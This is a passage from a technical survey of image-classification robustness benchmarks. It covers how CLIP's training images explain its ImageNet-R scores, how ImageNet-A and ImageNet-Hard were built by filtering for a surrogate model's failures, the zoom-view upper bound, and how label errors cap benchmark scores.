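The most serious limitation is that ImageNet-R's images came from the web, as do those in the largest training sets. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pre-training a ResNeXt-101 on Instagram images cut its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, whereas DeepAugment and AugMix together cut it only to 47.9%. On ImageNet-C, the augmentations did better than the pre-training. Instagram has many artistic renditions, and the team noted that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the pre-trained network without examining its training images.

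### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R with a clean accuracy of 63.4%. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores only 39.8% on ImageNet-R, despite its higher clean accuracy of 77.2%.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's advantage: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the phrases that describe the classes at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with captions. It compares models by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts.

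To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images and their class labels. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R. An ordinary classifier trained on 30% of the images reached 29.3% and 10.8%. At similar ImageNet accuracy, learning from captions gave no advantage on renditions.

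Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a more varied set of images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, which has about 15 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on it reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted test sets. For comparison, they took a network that had learned from the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness.

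The other possible causes had little or no effect on robustness. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data changes accuracy but not effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials, rewording the test-time phrases had no more effect than mixing in random guesses, and networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses gained little or no robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which images it trained on. They did not establish why those images helped. A wide variety of photographs could have taught CLIP to recognise shapes in general, or the training set could have contained many drawings.

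### Removing images that resemble the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the test images and their close relatives. They found near-duplicates for only 297 of the 30,000 ImageNet-R images, about 1%, and for 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch. Looser resemblance was common, and for 88% of ImageNet-R images the most similar training image was in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet.

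A LAION-trained CLIP model was also more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch images that resembled its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the images with no similar counterpart there and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. This correlation doesn't show that resemblance improves accuracy, because common, easily recognised drawings may also have many counterparts.

To test the cause, the team removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s(t, x) between a test image t and a training image x by comparing the outputs of an existing CLIP image encoder. The procedure had three steps:

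1. For each test image tᵢ, find its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, sᵢ = max over x in ImageNet of s(tᵢ, x).
2. Remove every LAION image x for which s(tᵢ, x) > sᵢ for any test image.
3. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains and test it.

The starting data were the ImageNet training set and a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. After step 2, no LAION image is closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image is.

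| Removed because of similarity to | Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| Any of six ImageNet test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

Removing the training images most similar to ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's accuracy on the benchmark by 3.4 points, but the model still scored almost 30 points higher than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

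Removing images similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered the ImageNet-R score by just as much, probably because the two test sets share a style and some of their drawings. This suggests that the score depended on more than close matches to individual test images. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this limit and did not claim to have measured how CLIP handles an entirely unseen style. Measuring that would have required a reliable way to find every rendition in the training set.

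### Removing the renditions themselves

A year later, much of the same team built such a tool. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted images with fine-grained texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, and kept only images classified with enough confidence to give 98% precision on validation data. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

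At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images are renditions by the strict threshold, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The shares are 13.9% and 1.2% by the ordinary thresholds. ImageNet-R is therefore far more unusual for a network trained on ImageNet than for one trained on LAION.

The team trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images that differed in their share of renditions. The scores below are top-1 accuracies in percent. The rendition score averages seven test sets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five styles from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and other images of the same objects. For the cleaned tests, the team used the classifiers to keep only clear examples of each type.

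| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Cleaned natural tests | Cleaned rendition tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When models were trained without renditions, their accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while their accuracy on natural images hardly changed. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, models trained only on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random LAION samples. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap within that range.

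The loss of ambiguous images does not explain the drop. The filter that produced LAION-Natural also removed many of these images, but the mixed training set lacks them too, and the model trained on it did as well on renditions as the one trained on a random sample.

The team did not control which objects appeared in the natural and rendition sets, so part of the difference could come from the mix of classes. Even at 98% precision, the filter could also have wrongly let about a million images into LAION-Natural. If any of those are renditions, they would have helped the natural-only model, and it would score even lower without them.

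### How both results can be true

The Tübingen team's two experiments tested different things. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images similar to the six test sets and showed that CLIP does not need to have seen a close match for each test image. At least 11 million renditions remained in that training set, enough to teach a model what drawings look like. The 2024 experiment showed that CLIP must have seen renditions to do as well as it does.

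In their later paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues say their result directly challenges the earlier one. It challenges the suggestion that CLIP had learned features that carry over to large distribution shifts, but not the finding about close matches. Fang and colleagues had left open which property of the training images helped, and the later result shows that, to a large extent, it was that many of them were renditions.

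A web-scale model's ImageNet-R score therefore mostly reflects how well it recognises objects in styles it saw in training, and is not evidence of out-of-distribution robustness. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about the blur and compression in ImageNet-C.

The overlap also complicates comparisons between web-scale models. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and a version trained on LAION-400M have nearly equal clean accuracies, 63.4% and 62.9%, but score 69.2% and 73.5% on ImageNet-R. That 4.3-point gap is far larger than sampling noise. Because OpenAI's training set is private, outsiders cannot check whether the LAION version generalizes better to new styles or was trained on more drawings.

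### Learning one style from others

Removing all renditions at once does not show whether a model could learn to classify sketches by training on paintings and clip art. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained small CLIP models on mostly natural images and added other styles from DomainNet in controlled combinations. They kept the amount of data roughly constant and the mix of classes the same, which addresses one of the uncertainties about LAION-Natural. They then tested all the models on classifying sketches of the same objects.

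| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.5 |
| Natural images and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the test | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside the test | 36.9 |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3 |

The last three rows all include the natural images and other styles. Adding only other styles closed about 40% of the gap between the model trained only on natural images and the one that had seen sketches of the tested objects. A model can therefore learn something general about renditions, but having seen the particular style and object still helps a lot.

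Adding sketches of only some of the candidate classes to the training data slightly reduced accuracy on the rest. The model may have learned that any sketch must belong to one of the classes it had seen sketched. Accuracy rose when the added sketches showed objects that weren't among the test classes, since this shortcut would have been useless there.

The benefit also depended on the style. Other styles helped with clip art and sketches, but not with Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles. A pooled score like ImageNet-R's would not show this difference.

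Kempf and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers also became more robust when trained on more styles, though CLIP was still more robust. This agrees with Fang and colleagues that the training images matter, but suggests that the training method may matter more than they found.

### Testing for overlap without retraining

Training CLIP repeatedly on filtered data takes a lot of compute. The 28 or so models in the 2024 study took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Outsiders also can't use this approach when the training data is private. Researchers have tried two substitutes that need less compute.

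*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) splits existing test sets by how well a pre-trained model already matches each image with its label. Well-matched images form an "in-pretraining" set and poorly matched ones an "out-of-pretraining" set. A threshold excludes the worst-matched images because most of them turned out to have wrong labels. Despite the name "out-of-pretraining", a poor match doesn't establish that the pretraining data lacked similar images, since the image may just be difficult.

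*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) takes a pretrained CLIP model and trains it to forget the styles in DomainNet, while also training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. It then tests the model on different datasets, because making the model forget the test styles directly would unfairly penalise the methods being compared. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, but only approximates a model that never saw those styles.

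Another option is to test a different kind of shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that CLIP and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, with no training on the task, did very well when the visual style changed. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person videos of people working in kitchens, the better of the two reached only 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for a standard model trained on other kitchen footage. That extra training makes the comparison uneven, but the result shows that doing well on new styles doesn't guarantee doing well on other changes.

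Collecting newer images would not solve the problem by itself. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tests forecasting models on time series recorded after the models were trained. One model family had its largest advantage in the domain that made up most of one member's training data, even though the test observations were new. The paper concludes that a test of generalisation must hold out whole domains and not just recent dates, which requires developers to disclose what their models trained on. Similarly, a model has probably trained on thousands of cartoons that resemble one drawn after its training ended.

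## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard: images chosen because a model failed on them

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded ordinary photographs of ImageNet objects and kept 7,500 that a ResNet-50 misclassified, without altering the images or deciding in advance on a kind of shift, such as noise or drawing style. ImageNet-Hard (2023) applies the same idea to images from existing test sets, with a CLIP model as the filter.

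The aim was to remove images that a network can classify using a shortcut. ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and a network can often recognise a cow from the green pasture around it. Removing every image that a network already classifies correctly should eliminate many of these easy cases.

### Filtering photographs with ResNet-50

The team picked 200 ImageNet classes that are different enough for any confusion between them to be a serious mistake. They avoided rare classes, classes that had changed a lot since 2012 (such as iPods), common backdrops (such as valleys) and overlapping classes (such as "honeycomb" and "bee"). They then built the set in five steps:

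1. Download photographs that users had tagged with a class name, from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites.
2. Run two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph, and delete the photograph if they classify any crop correctly.
3. Delete it as well if either network gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 examples of each confusion, because some, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common.
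5. Select clear, correctly labelled images by hand. Graduate students memorised the classes so that they could reject photographs showing more than one.

For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks reduced these to 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, from which the students chose 80. The final set therefore depends on human choices as well as the networks' failures. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

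### Why the score depends on the filter

The two ResNet-50s are surrogate models, meaning that their failures decide which images enter the test. If f is the surrogate and g is another model, then, ignoring the selection by hand, g's accuracy on the filtered set is

P(g right | f wrong) = [ P(g right) − P(both right) ] / P(f wrong)

The surrogate itself scores zero because the two terms in the numerator are equal. For other models, the score depends on their accuracy and on how often they are right on the same photographs as the surrogate, so two equally accurate models can score differently. Suppose the surrogate and two other models each classify 75% of the unfiltered photographs correctly. The first model and the surrogate are both right on 70% of the photographs, so the first model scores (75 − 70) / 25 = 20% on the filtered set. The second model and the surrogate are both right on only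 65%, so the second model scores 40%.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ResNet-50 from the torchvision software library scored 0.2% on ImageNet-A. That is below the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes, probably because the same weights were used to filter the images. AlexNet, whose clean accuracy is about 20 points lower, scored 1.8%.

The photographs were also hard for other networks of the time. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, it scored 2.2%, and DenseNet-121 scored the same, so only a couple of points of the surrogate's accuracy drop came from its particular weights. Selecting images that several surrogates fail on, as some later benchmarks do, makes the scores less dependent on any one model.

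A low score also doesn't show why a model failed. After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, the team reported that networks relied on colour and texture, applied a concept too widely (such as extending "tricycle" to bicycles and circles) or linked an object with its usual surroundings, such as shovels with snow. In different frames of one swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. But ImageNet-A does not label its images by cause of failure, so its score cannot be broken down the way ImageNet-C's can be by type of corruption.

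### What raised accuracy on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues tested changes to the training method, the training data and the network.

| Network or training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 |
| with adversarial training | 1.7 |
| with style transfer | 2.3 |
| with AugMix | 3.8 |
| with CutMix (pasting part of one photograph into another) | 7.3 |
| with pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 11.4 |
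| ResNet-152 (a larger version) | 6.1 |
| Res2Net-50 (a ResNet with redesigned blocks) | 14.6 |
| DeiT-small (a transformer of similar size to Res2Net-50) | 19.1 |
| DeiT-base (a larger transformer) | 28.2 |

"Natural Adversarial Examples" concluded that better architectures were the most promising way to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A, since no augmentation added much more than 5 points. Later results weaken this conclusion. Taesiri and colleagues measured 16.6% for a ResNet-50 using torchvision's second set of weights, which were trained with heavier augmentation. This is higher than Res2Net-50's score, even though the ResNet-50 architecture was unchanged. DeiT was also trained with strong augmentation, so its advantage does not come from its architecture alone.

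Training methods rank differently on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so neither test can replace the other. In Taesiri and colleagues' measurements, DeepAugment with AugMix scored 46.8% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and 3.9% on the photographs in ImageNet-A. CutMix with MoEx, which exchanges feature statistics between images, scored 35.5% on ImageNet-R and 8.0% on ImageNet-A.

At first ImageNet-A had a floor effect. AlexNet, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the new ResNet-50 all scored between 1.8% and 2.2%, despite large differences in clean accuracy. Scores spread out as networks became stronger. MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-Base have the same clean accuracy, 83.5%, but score 36.0% and 34.0% on ImageNet-A. With 7,500 images, the standard error of that gap is about 0.8 points, so ImageNet-A separates the two models even though clean accuracy does not. The gap is harder to interpret, because ConvNeXt is built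 from convolutions, as ResNet-50 is, and so may share more of the surrogate's mistakes.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a few thousand ImageNet-A images did not help it classify the rest. After training on 80% of the dataset, it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%.

### The zoom study: 324 views of every image

One possible cause of failure is that the standard way of preparing an image frames the object badly. Software usually resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. A small object stays small, and one near the edge may disappear. Taesiri and colleagues tested how much framing matters:

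1. Resize the image so that its shorter side has one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels.
2. Divide the resized image into a grid of three rows and three columns.
3. Cut out a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the centre of each cell, and fill any area beyond the image's edge with zeros.

This gives 36 × 9 = 324 views of each image. The team counted an image as solved if the model classified at least one view correctly.

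They tested six models: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B/32 and the CLIP model ViT-L/14. Four of the six test sets were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, a set of smartphone photographs of objects with controlled viewpoints and backgrounds. The other two were the ImageNet validation images with their original labels and the same images with corrected labels, called ReaL. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent, first with one standard view and then with the best of 324 views.

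| Model | ImageNet | ReaL | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 / 90.0 | 62.7 / 93.9 | 1.8 / 42.2 | 21.1 / 55.5 | 10.1 / 29.5 | 14.2 / 59.7 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 / 95.3 | 78.9 / 97.9 | 2.7 / 58.3 | 27.0 / 60.9 | 16.8 / 39.9 | 28.3 / 71.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 / 95.2 | 76.9 / 97.8 | 1.4 / 58.9 | 32.1 / 66.9 | 19.4 / 43.7 | 27.6 / 71.4 |
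| ResNet-50 | 75.8 / 96.8 | 82.6 / 98.6 | 0.2 / 66.7 | 35.4 / 68.8 | 22.9 / 47.6 | 36.2 / 76.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 / 97.2 | 81.9 / 98.8 | 9.6 / 78.0 | 41.3 / 75.6 | 26.8 / 56.0 | 30.9 / 79.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 / 96.8 | 80.7 / 98.7 | 71.3 / 98.5 | 87.7 / 99.2 | 58.2 / 89.0 | 66.3 / 93.1 |
| Independent random guesses | 0.1 / 28 | 0.1 / 28 | 0.5 / 80 | 0.5 / 80 | 0.1 / 28 | 0.9 / 94 |

The best view raised the accuracy of the five ImageNet-trained networks by 40 to 68 points on ImageNet-A and by 41 to 48 points on ObjectNet. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 27 points on both datasets.

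### Why the best of 324 views is an upper bound

The second number in each cell is not the accuracy of any working classifier. For n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

U(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxᵥ 1[ f(v(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

where v ranges over the 324 views and 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Finding the best view requires the label yᵢ, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. Without it, a user has 324 predictions, many of them different, and no way of knowing which to believe.

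With 324 attempts per image, a model will also get some images right by luck. The last row of the table, calculated for this reference, shows how often at least one of 324 independent random guesses would be right. Taesiri and colleagues give baselines of 32.4% for tests with 1,000 classes and 100% for the smaller ones, which assume that no guess is repeated. By either calculation, none of the ImageNet-trained networks beats guessing on ImageNet-A, even with the best view. The bound is informative for ImageNet, where the models are far above the baseline, but much less informative for tests with only 200 classes.

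A version with fewer views gives better evidence. For each model and test set, the team picked the 36 views that together solved the most images. With 36 views, random guessing would solve about 17% of ImageNet-A, but ResNet-50 solved 55.7% and ViT-B/32 solved 68.4%. Framing clearly matters, although the team needed the labels to choose the views.

They also masked the main object in each ImageNet photograph. ViT-B/32 still classified 9.7% of the images correctly from one view, and 39.7% with the best zoomed view. The bound is therefore generous, because a correct label from one of many views doesn't show that the model recognised the object, or even that the object was visible.

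Methods that don't use the label recover only part of the gain. One method runs the model on many enlarged views of an image and accepts the most confident prediction. This raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 9.6% to 24.7%, about a fifth of the way to its upper bound, but lowered it by 1.4 points on ImageNet and 7.1 on sketches. Averaging the predictions instead raised accuracy by 3.6 points on ImageNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-A.

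The team also changed MEMO, a test-time adaptation method that adjusts the network separately for each test image until its predictions are confident and consistent across altered copies of that image. Making the copies by random zooming instead of with AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by an average of 1.1 points across three versions of ResNet-50.

Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from learning where to look, since AlexNet with the best view reaches 90.0% on ImageNet. However, this comparison gives AlexNet 324 attempts per image and a modern network only one. The results on sketches are also evidence against this as a general explanation. Even with the best view, AlexNet correctly classifies only 29.5% of them, about as many as 324 random guesses per image would, while CLIP correctly classifies 89.0%.

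### Objects in the middle of the picture

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, the upper bound was about 25 points higher with crops from the grid's central cell than with crops from the worst outer cell. The gap was about 23 points on ObjectNet and between 1 and 5 points on the other test sets.

Because of this centre bias, enlarging every ImageNet-A photograph and cropping to the centre increased ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.6%. This step requires no labels, but knowing that it would help requires knowledge of the test set.

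Any change of view should improve accuracy somewhat, since the surrogate had failed on particular crops at a particular scale. ResNet-50 scored between 2% and 3% when the team combined predictions from shrunken views, or from views at a scale of 224 pixels, which is about the same as a newly trained ResNet-50. It scored 16.1% when they used the most confident prediction from enlarged views. Avoiding the exact conditions under which the surrogate failed therefore seems to explain only 2 or 3 points, and the rest comes from seeing the centre of the picture in more detail.

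A model can therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by handling small, central objects in cluttered scenes better. An object detector found more objects per image in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, which fits this explanation. Unlike the other models, CLIP lost accuracy on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet when the images were zoomed in on the centre. The team suspects that CLIP needs some of the background.

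### ImageNet-Hard: what CLIP failed on in every view

CLIP ViT-L/14 could correctly classify 98.5% of ImageNet-A and 99.2% of ImageNet-R when given the best of 324 views of each image, so Taesiri and colleagues collected the images that it misclassified in every view. They searched ImageNet, ImageNetV2 (a newer collection made by the same procedure), ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

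They also included six ImageNet-C corruptions: impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur. They applied these to the full photographs because the published ImageNet-C images are already cropped, which removed the object from some of them.

| Stage of cleaning | Images left |
|---|---|
| CLIP fails on all 324 views | 13,925 |
| After removing obviously unusable images, such as an all-black "great white shark" | 13,630 |
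| After a review of 3,133 doubtful labels | 11,350 |
| After removing classes with near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" | 10,980 |

Three students each judged all 3,133 doubtful images, and 38 others each judged a random 50. An image stayed if all three main reviewers accepted its label, or if two did and every additional reviewer of that image accepted it too. The reviewers rejected 2,280 of the images, nearly three quarters.

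In the finished benchmark, models receive one standard view of each image and choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For images from ImageNet and ImageNet-C, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any label in the original or ReaL set.

| Model | Image width (pixels) | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (the surrogate) | 224 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 336 | 2.0 |
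| AlexNet | 224 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 18.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 600 | 23.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 800 | 39.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | 224 | 10.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on DataComp | 224 | 15.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B | 224 | 15.9 |

The surrogate again scores lowest, below AlexNet. OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on public data, do better but probably still share many of CLIP's failures. All 68 that the team tested scored below 16%, and the largest was only about a point ahead of ResNet-50, a far weaker model on most other tests.

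ImageNet-Hard scores are more useful for comparing models within one family. Among OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rises with size, from 6.1% for ViT-B/32 through 7.2%, 10.1%, 13.0% and 14.0% to 15.9% for ViT-bigG/14. The benchmark has about 11,000 images, so the standard error of the difference between two scores in this range is around half a point. ImageNet-Hard can therefore rank models that are about equally similar to the surrogate, but a comparison of CLIP models with ImageNet-trained ones also reflects how similar each model is to the surrogate.

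Taesiri and colleagues noticed that networks working at higher resolution tended to score better. But those networks are also larger, and the scores of the two CLIP versions differ by only 0.2 points despite their different resolutions. When the team upscaled the photographs with an image generator, every model's score fell, with EfficientNet-L2's falling to 28.4%.

To categorize EfficientNet-L2's remaining errors, the team gave a language model the labeled and predicted class names for each one. It classified 39.4% as confusions between related classes, such as bucket and barrel, and 60.6% as confusions between unrelated ones, such as llama and plectrum. Because the language model received only the names, it could not distinguish wrong predictions from wrong labels.

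The score of 39.0% dates from 2023. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *imagenet hard*, lists the same results, so it doesn't show how well 2026 models would do. Researchers still use the benchmark for smaller networks. *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (2025) uses it, along with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, to check that a ResNet-50 trained on fewer, selected images generalises as well as one trained on all of them.

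### How filtering for failure collects wrong labels

A model can fail on an image because the image is hard or because its label is wrong. Suppose a share e of the labels in a collection is wrong. A surrogate matches the label on a share a of the correctly labelled images and on a share b of the wrongly labelled ones. Among the images it fails on, the share with wrong labels is

e(1 − b) / [ e(1 − b) + (1 − e)(1 − a) ]

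For example, suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the surrogate's predictions match 10% of those. If the surrogate is right on 80% of the correctly labelled images, 19% of its failures have wrong labels. If it is right on 98%, the figure is 70%. A stronger surrogate finds harder images, but a larger share of them have wrong labels. Giving the surrogate 324 attempts has the same effect, because it removes most of the correctly labelled images.

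In ImageNet-Hard, for example, cleaning removed 2,945 of the 13,925 images the filter had selected (21%), and the team estimates that 14.7% of the labels in the finished set are still wrong. The removed images and the estimated remaining mislabeled ones make up about a third of the original selection.

ImageNet-A drew on a different source and was checked more strictly by hand, but it also has labeling errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many by using two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a web-trained relative of CLIP. The models agreed on a class for 3,541 ImageNet-A images, and their shared prediction contradicted the label for 14.8% of these. On ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, it was wrong only 2.6% of the time, judged by corrected labels. Attributing the difference to wrong labels gives (14.8% − 2.6%) × 3,541, or about 433 errors.

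That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A, the highest share of the study's six derived test sets, compared with 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, 2.3% for ObjectNet and 1.5% for ImageNet-R. Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the method misses wrong labels on images where the two models disagree. But the method also assumes that the models have no more mistakes in common on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for photographs chosen to be difficult, so the true figure for ImageNet-A could be below 5.8%.

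### Relabelling ImageNet

The original validation labels are also flawed because each image has only one. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a telephone, but a model that names an object other than the labeled one is marked wrong. Multi-label evaluation accepts any valid label, so accuracy is the share of images i for which the model's best guess pᵢ is in the set of accepted labels Lᵢ.

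Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues introduced the ReaL labels for this purpose in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They relabelled the whole validation set and, by Volkov and colleagues' count, gave 14.9% of the images more than one label. According to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), ReaL also leaves out some images that are ambiguous or show none of the 1,000 classes. In the zoom study, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 82.6% under the ReaL labels, and AlexNet's rose from 56.2% to 62.7%. The gap between them stayed at about 20 points, so the more forgiving labels did not make the two networks harder to tell apart.

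In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed and categorised the remaining mistakes by hand. Because top models score above 90%, this is much less work than relabelling every image. But reviewing only the mistakes misses cases where a model's prediction matches an incorrect label, because those count as correct.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch in 2026. A third of the images received more than one label, and 3.8% showed none of the classes. Much of the same team had earlier relabelled 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) and found that about 5% of those images had no valid class.

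The share of multi-label images depends heavily on the instructions annotators follow. Earlier projects put it between 11.0% and 21.6%. The 2026 annotators first tried to mark every visible object, including ones only a few dozen pixels wide, but later marked only objects that stand out at first sight. Even careful annotators made mistakes, and when GPT-4o's answers differed from theirs on a set of difficult images, they accepted GPT-4o's about half the time.

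Correcting the labels changed some models' scores much more than others'. The accuracies below are percentages and exclude images with no valid class.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | One object, original label right | One object, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 36.3 |
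| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |

The last two columns use the new labels. EVA-02 is the most accurate model when the original label is right and the least accurate when that label is wrong. It was trained on ImageNet's labels and seems to have learned some of their errors. The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 to 13.7 points under the new labels because part of the original gap reflected agreement with the annotators rather than better recognition.

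Accepting several labels makes crowded images easier, since a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the objects. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested models on 38,628 crops that each contain one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, while SigLIP2-g's fell from 89.0% to 78.9%, which put SigLIP2-g ahead.

### Ceilings below 100%

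If a share e of a test's labels is wrong, a model that always answers correctly can score at most 1 − e. It may score less, because when an image contains several objects, the model can correctly name one that the label omits. For ImageNet-Hard, the estimate that 14.7% of labels are wrong implies a maximum of about 85%, and the 2023 scores were well below that. For ImageNet-A, 433 wrong labels would imply a maximum of about 94%.

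Of the 48,114 ImageNet validation images that show at least one valid class, 4,150 have a wrong original label, so a perfect recogniser could score at most 91.4% with the original labels. A model that has learned the annotators' habits can exceed this ceiling. EVA-02 scores 91.3%, even though it makes mistakes on correctly labelled images.

A calculation from Volkov and colleagues' figures shows that its correct answers on those images account for at most 88.5 points of that score. The other 2.8 points or more must come from matching wrong labels on at least 1,370 images, a third of all those with a wrong label. Near the ceiling, a model can score higher on the original labels by recognizing images better or by reproducing more of the label errors, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

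Small leads are especially unreliable for this reason. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested web-trained models on the original validation set and on a cleaner version. SigLIP 2 led an OpenCLIP model by 85.0% to 84.4% on the original set but trailed it by 92.9% to 93.2% on the cleaner one.

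## Comparing hundreds of models: robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

A model can score higher on a shifted test set because it copes better with the shift, or only because it recognises objects better in general. To separate the two, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The study produced about a billion predictions, roughly 100 times as many as earlier studies.

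The team called a shift natural if its images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to make it, for example with noise, artistic textures or adversarial changes. Three of the natural test sets recur in later work:

- ImageNetV2, the newer collection made by ImageNet's procedure, has 10,000 images in each of its variants.
- ObjectNet, the smartphone photographs with controlled viewpoints and backgrounds, has 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
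- ImageNet-Sketch, the set of black-and-white drawings, covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

These counts come from the dataset descriptions in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

### Effective and relative robustness

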